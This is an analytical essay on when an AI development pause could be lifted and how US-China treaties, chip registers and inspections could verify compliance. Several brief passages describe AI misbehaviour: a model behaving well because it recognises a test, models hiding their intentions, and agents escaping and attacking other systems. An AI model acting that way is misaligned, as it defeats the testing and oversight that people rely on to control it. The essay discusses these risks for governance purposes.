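In an adversarial test, skilled people try to make a model do something harmful. Finke describes one in which well-paid testers attacked a protected system for a total of about 3,000 hours. None found a single method that produced harmful answers in all ten test cases, though they got harmful answers in many individual cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people beat all ten cases within five days.

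One condition for relaxing restrictions could be that a model above a stated level of capability completes such a test without producing anything harmful. The capability requirement matters because a model that refuses every request would otherwise pass easily. Governments would also have to set the number of testers, their time and rewards, and the definition of harm before testing began.

Even a thorough test is small compared with ordinary use. If ten million people each use a model for one minute a day, that adds up to about 167,000 hours of use daily, or 55 times the 3,000 hours in that test. Most of those people won't attack it, but a few will, and they can share whatever works.

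A developer could cheat by training the model on the test cases or lobbying for a narrow definition of harm. Testers could cheat too. A government that wanted to prolong the pause could do so by paying for a single successful attack. An intelligence service might find a weakness, let the model pass and save the weakness for later use. Secret test cases and large public rewards would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

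This condition is the closest of the three candidates to being usable, because developers already run such tests and the result is fairly clear. The public challenge suggests that passing would still be difficult. But a pass would mainly be evidence about misuse. A model that behaved well because it recognised the test could still be dangerous when working autonomously, so meeting this condition alone should never be enough to end a pause.

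### An accepted safety case

A safety case could combine these kinds of evidence. In it, the developer would argue that training a model under the next, higher cap and using it in stated ways would carry less than an agreed chance of catastrophe. The developer might show that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that monitoring and other safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause harm. The argument from lack of ability works for weak models but will stop working as models improve. Independent reviewers would look for flaws in the safety case and repeat the important tests.

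Mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence of safety. Finke describes a research plan in which scientists would extract the algorithms inside a neural network and prove that they meet safety requirements. Many developers think this is intractable. A less demanding plan is to list all the concepts a model uses and show that they explain its outputs, but researchers have not agreed on a version precise enough to serve as a condition. As Westover argued when discussing pacing, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model.

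Small doubts also accumulate. If a case depends on five independent claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. To be 99% sure of the whole case, they would need to be about 99.8% sure of each one.

The developer writes the case for resuming, so it can choose convenient assumptions and leave out experiments that failed. Reviewers would need the full records, and requiring developers to register important tests before running them would make omissions easier to spot. Opponents of resuming can also exploit the process by continually raising new questions. The standard should therefore list the claims a developer must establish and set reviewers a deadline for objections.

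A safety case is the furthest of the three from being ready for very powerful models, but it may be the best condition for raising a cap gradually. Each case would only need to cover the next step, and reviewers could use what they learned from the previous case. Finke makes the related suggestion that companies develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into ones that would be enough to relax an agreement.

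### Public support

If resuming development requires strong public support, what pollsters ask matters a great deal. Most Americans dislike the current pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a survey from February 2026, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October with nearly the same result.

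Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* tested a position almost identical to the rules-first one. Bryson Gillette Insights' *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the Future of Life Institute's poll, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the poll's main result. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked people to choose between policies.

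| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette Insights, September–October 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it is controllable and safe |
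| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether companies should have to prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
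| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | How fast AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. People who support a ban therefore seem to want largely to have AI regulated. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

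A government could use these poll results to argue either that the public opposes resuming or that it already supports resuming under mandatory standards. To prevent this, an agreement would have to specify the poll question, the required majority and the pollster at the start. It would also have to specify which countries' polls count. All these polls are American, and Finke notes that data are sparse in most countries.

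Even the US poll results warrant some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, although its pollster told respondents about both the benefits and the risks. The AI Policy Institute recruited people through opt-in online panels. Opinion could also shift after a frightening incident or an expensive advertising campaign, neither of which would change how safe the technology was. Public support is a good reason to seek consent before resuming development, but it cannot replace evidence of safety.

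### Lifting too early and never lifting

Lifting the limits too early may cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent, but never lifting them would deprive people of the medicine and prosperity that safe AI could bring. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett thought governments could halt AI development indefinitely by banning advanced AI outright, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or writing rules so strict that nobody could comply. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expected AI to follow a similar path by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions. Hardware would also pile up during the pause, making it look more dangerous to resume every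 year.

Barnett argued that a pause would become harder to enforce as algorithms and chips improve, because dangerous training runs would get cheaper and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers as well as data centres. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

One critic replied that this makes a permanent pause less likely, since people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Another argued that under a moratorium, governments could keep banning dangerous systems while permitting any type that experts found safe, much as a ban on nuclear tests allows laboratory research. Barnett did not object to lasting rules against dangerous AI, provided somebody knew how to write them, but did not consider them a pause.

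PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* recommends stating clearly when development should resume, and restricting only the largest general models. Clear conditions help, but PauseAI's own condition is that building provably safe AI becomes possible. If Barnett is right about how hard that is, even a clearly stated condition could produce a permanent ban.

#### Why stricter conditions are not always better

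Suppose a panel reviews the limits on AI development once a year. While AI is too dangerous, each review has a 5% chance of wrongly lifting them. Once AI is safe enough, each review has a 20% chance of correctly lifting them. Over ten dangerous years, the chance of lifting the limits too early is about 40%. If they are still in place when AI becomes safe enough, they stay for another five years on average.

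A stricter panel might cut the yearly chance of lifting the pause too early to 1%, and the yearly chance of lifting it once development is safe to 5%. The risk of lifting too early over ten years would fall to about 10%, but the average wait once development is safe would grow to 20 years. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, so governments should spend heavily during a pause on learning how to test and understand models. If the panel has published no draft criteria after two years, or rewrites them whenever a developer comes close to meeting them, that is a sign the pause is failing.

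Raising the cap in small steps also makes a mistake less harmful. If a model trained under the new cap behaves badly, governments can lower the cap again, as long as nobody has published the model's weights or let it escape. They should therefore forbid anyone to publish the weights at each new level until the next review.

Because algorithms keep improving, developers could train more and more capable models under an unchanged cap without having to show that the models were safe. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to restrict research or lower the cap.

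## Extending the regime to other countries

A government can set and raise a cap on training only for developers in its jurisdiction. If American companies had to wait for the cap to rise and Chinese companies did not, the most capable models might soon come from China, where American regulators have no power.

### Acting alone

How soon that would happen depends on the gap between the two countries. The latest estimate, from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up about six months after an American pause, based on comparisons by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They thought the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world. These figures are rough, partly because companies keep some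 of their strongest models private.

One reply is that a domestic limit also slows rivals who copy American models. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up without new American models to learn from, which is longer than the American lead. But once a rival has caught up, it can keep advancing on its own. A halt also does little to slow anyone who can steal the halted company's best model weights.

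Another reply is that hardly any countries can train frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield also expected frontier training to become so expensive that almost nobody could afford it.

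The point about chips has held up better than the point about cost. Kaplan reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at half speed, could perform 10^26 operations in under eight months. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost a little over $300 million, which dozens of governments could afford. Most of those governments lack the researchers and the methods, but researchers can move and methods spread. So a national regime could probably last about a year without making matters worse, but a longer one needs other countries to take part.

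### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a complete treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and other countries would join beneath them. A technical body would write the detailed rules, which either of the two powers could veto.

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Anyone who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and could use only methods on an approved list. The rest of the system would take longer to set up:

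1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and puts it in a declared facility. Large data centres can stay where they are, under their existing owners.
2. Inspectors watch those facilities continuously. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
3. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that nobody can monitor stops making AI chips.
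4. Each country bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or help people train them in secret.

Countries would have a good reason to join, because members could keep running existing models and buying chips, while outsiders could buy neither chips nor chipmaking machines. Bringing in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is diplomatically difficult because China claims it. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

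A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

The treaty would bind smaller countries much more tightly than its two leaders, the United States and China, even though those two matter most. The Council acts only by consensus, even to approve a surprise inspection. Read literally, this rule would let China block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States block one of an American site. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would itself look suspicious.

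Critics worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think superintelligence built on the current path could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They dislike the research ban but defend it because better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers.

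They concede that neither government was worried enough to sign such a treaty in 2025. They therefore describe a slower route, in which the two countries would first make joint declarations, then set up secure lines and exchange confidential lists of data centres, and only later negotiate limits.

A more serious problem is that a treaty signed now would need stricter monitoring than the draft requires. The draft mainly controls training, because in August 2025 it did not seem that running existing models could speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do so, inspectors would also have to control how people use them, which is far more intrusive. By Amodei's account, models reached that point around the summer of 2026.

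### A shared speed limit

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a less restrictive deal called Plan A, released on 9 July 2026, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). It is a year-by-year story of what the project thinks governments should do, rather than a prediction. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the United States proposes joint regulation and China accepts, because it shares some of the same fears and would otherwise lose the race. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, then use customer records to find existing chips. They move nearly all of these into data centres that both sides can audit with monitoring equipment, which would take one to two years to develop.

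After that, development continues under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Existing companies still train the models, and everyone in the world can use them. In the mid-2030s, AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and the two governments stop raising the ceiling. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment until the governments are confident enough to go further. Other countries join as something like observers, in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

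Alexander's main fear about going slower is that the agreement would collapse, as arms control between the United States and Russia eventually did. The project estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the computing power the other had added under it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres, or the US could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory.

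Hiding even 1.5% of a country's chips could leave enough for a large training run. If a country has two million H100-class chips and hides 30,000 of them, the hidden chips, running at half speed, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 11 weeks and break the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in less than a day. Under Plan A, the hidden programme falls behind because the open programmes have far more chips and keep advancing. Under a full halt, the open programmes stop advancing, so the hidden one can overtake them. A halt therefore needs much better detection than Plan A does, and Scher and colleagues are right to focus on the number of hidden chips rather than the percentage.

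The project's estimate is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain about them.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can show whether a country is keeping a bargain but can't settle who should come out ahead. This may be the hardest objection to answer. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be most reluctant to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept America clearly ahead as containment. The project essentially answers that both governments will come to fear an uncontrolled race more than a tie. That is possible, but neither government has acted that way so far.

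Other critics think the plan controls the wrong thing. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to discover and publish a way to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to make spreading such ideas a crime. A defender replied that Plan A already tries hard to slow progress in algorithms. A Plan A author added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. The same author said that Plan S, a stricter option in the document, might be better than Plan A.

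### Four institutions built on access to chips

Belfield's design starts from national regulation and uses chips as the reward for joining. It has four parts, which governments could build gradually:

- **Domestic regulation.** Developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. They also improve their security, let auditors see how data centres are used, and pass independent tests before release.
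- **An international agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would promote research and share benefits as well as check compliance. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, start by testing models, and move on to trial inspections of data centres.
- **A chip agreement.** Every advanced chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a register. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where they should be. Countries whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips.
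- **An allied project.** The United States and its allies would train frontier models together with companies, beginning with a pilot and eventually absorbing the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

A developer that broke the rules would have to stop the training run and might face penalties. Its government could also prevent it from gathering enough chips for another run. A country that broke the rules would lose its supply of chips.

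Belfield anticipates the objection that this would take too long, and admits it might take years or decades, as nuclear regulation did. But Belfield argues that each step is modest and that governments have already taken the first ones. That argument was stronger in September 2024, before President Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety.

Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on computing power, and concedes that the design would be much less compelling if it didn't. Kaplan's December 2026 figures are evidence against this assumption, since he attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The threat to cut off chips is weak against a country that can make its own, and China's domestic industry already produces some notable AI chips. The design would probably work best for countries that have to import their chips.

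| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | United States and China | United States and China | National governments, then allies |
| What it limits | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Capability, under a rising ceiling | Unapproved training and uncertified imports of chips |
| Worst penalty | Military attack on data centres | Destruction of chips added under the deal | Loss of access to chips |
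| Main weakness | Neither leader can easily be forced to comply | Each side may want the lead | Slow, and weak against a country that makes its own chips |

### Checking that others comply

All three designs depend on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that there are workable ways to verify international AI agreements, though detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would face severe political obstacles.

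| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large data centres and missing deliveries | Small clusters and smuggled chips | Sales records and satellite images exist, but no shared register |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared or missing hardware | What the chips are computing | For nuclear sites, but no treaty covers AI |
| Checking workloads | Large training runs on declared chips | Anything on hidden chips | Partly; secure versions may be years away |
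| Interviews and whistleblowers | Banned research and secret sites | Small, loyal teams | Some national protections, but no international system |

#### Counting chips

Inspectors would start with the manufacturers' sales records, which should show where most chips went because so few companies produce them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print them.

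Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a big site needs transmission lines that satellites can see. A government could disguise a site as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of electricity, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too.

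Satellite images also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found mismatches between commercial announcements and the construction visible from space.

Someone might try to avoid the regime by linking thousands of small computers, but *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Alexander's blog, reports that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. Nobody could do that secretly, so regulators would have little reason to monitor people's laptops, though that could change if algorithms keep improving.

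#### Inspecting data centres

Once inside a data center, inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras. The IAEA does similar work at more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The MIRI draft would also allow up to 20 surprise visits a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

An inspector can't tell by looking at 10,000 running chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Military and intelligence sites are even harder to inspect, because governments will not want foreigners inside them. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer visits at those sites, though other countries may suspect cheating there.

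#### Checking what the chips are doing

With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections, or measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also ask operators to declare their workloads, and could then rerun a sample to see whether the results match.

Sampling works well against large projects. Suppose inspectors rerun 1% of jobs at random, and a rerun always exposes a false declaration. They would have about a 99% chance of detecting a banned training run disguised as 500 separate jobs. If the same run were split into 50 longer jobs, the chance would fall to about 39%, so inspectors would need to sample more of the longest jobs.

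Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with work its owner hasn't declared. The auditor learns nothing else about the work.

Better monitoring could eventually be built into the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues expected secure versions to take another two to five years, and less secure ones to be available in months. Plan A is more optimistic. Its estimate, given in the interview with Kokotajlo, is that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

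It is unclear whether inspectors could recognise a permitted model doing forbidden research. A company's agents writing code for a customer may look much like agents writing code to train their successor. This is the largest gap in current methods because automated AI research is what worries people most.

#### Talking to people

A secret programme would have to draw its staff from a fairly small group of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they now work and place auditors in risky organisations. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A 1992 American law set a precedent by offering up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

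People can reveal things that satellites can't, such as a new algorithm or a plan to cheat. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, and informers may well not come forward if their government punishes them severely. Interviews also reveal trade secrets, so companies will resist them. These methods are much stronger together, because a country that cheated would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff all at once.

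### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promised a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that, before the summit, officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats. But the summit produced no major breakthroughs and the Chinese statement gave few details, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

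The hotline could still be valuable. If American agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither side agreed to limit training or admit inspectors. In the slower route that Scher and colleagues describe, the second of six stages includes secure lines of communication, annual disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments have announced neither of the last two.

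The leaders of the United States and China also talk about the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). But Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, so his remark about control is not an offer to slow down. Perry World House also notes that leading Chinese developers focus less on artificial general intelligence than American ones do.

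The United Nations has less power over AI than the American or Chinese government. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue gives every country a forum, but neither can inspect a data centre or restrict a model. In September, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China is more supportive of international institutions and proposed a new one in July 2025, but it has not offered to cap its own models.

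Unofficial talks have lasted longer. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds since 2019 and produced shared work on terminology. The Institute for Progress wants the official dialogue to produce joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability and to prepare verification measures. This seems the most useful next step because the two governments could test inspection methods without first agreeing on a limit.

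### Whether anyone can still stop AI

Arguably, governments can no longer stop AI but can still govern it. The basic methods and the weights of many capable models are already public, and the two leading powers both want the economic benefits. But advanced AI still depends on scarce chips, enormous buildings and a lot of electricity, so governments can set conditions on how companies use them.

The argument is persuasive about politics but weaker about technology. Inspectors who could enforce a ceiling on new training could also enforce a ban on it, since both require them to find the chips and check how they are used. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published models, and would forbid only substantial further training of them. A halt is harder mainly because it gives countries more reason to cheat and makes hidden chips more dangerous.

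Either kind of leverage will shrink as algorithms improve. Intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips. If some dangerous level of capability takes that many today, it will take about 1,100 in two years if efficiency triples each year, and fewer than 300 if it grows sixfold each year. Governments that want to be able to enforce an agreement therefore need to start registering chips and testing inspections well before they agree on what to limit.
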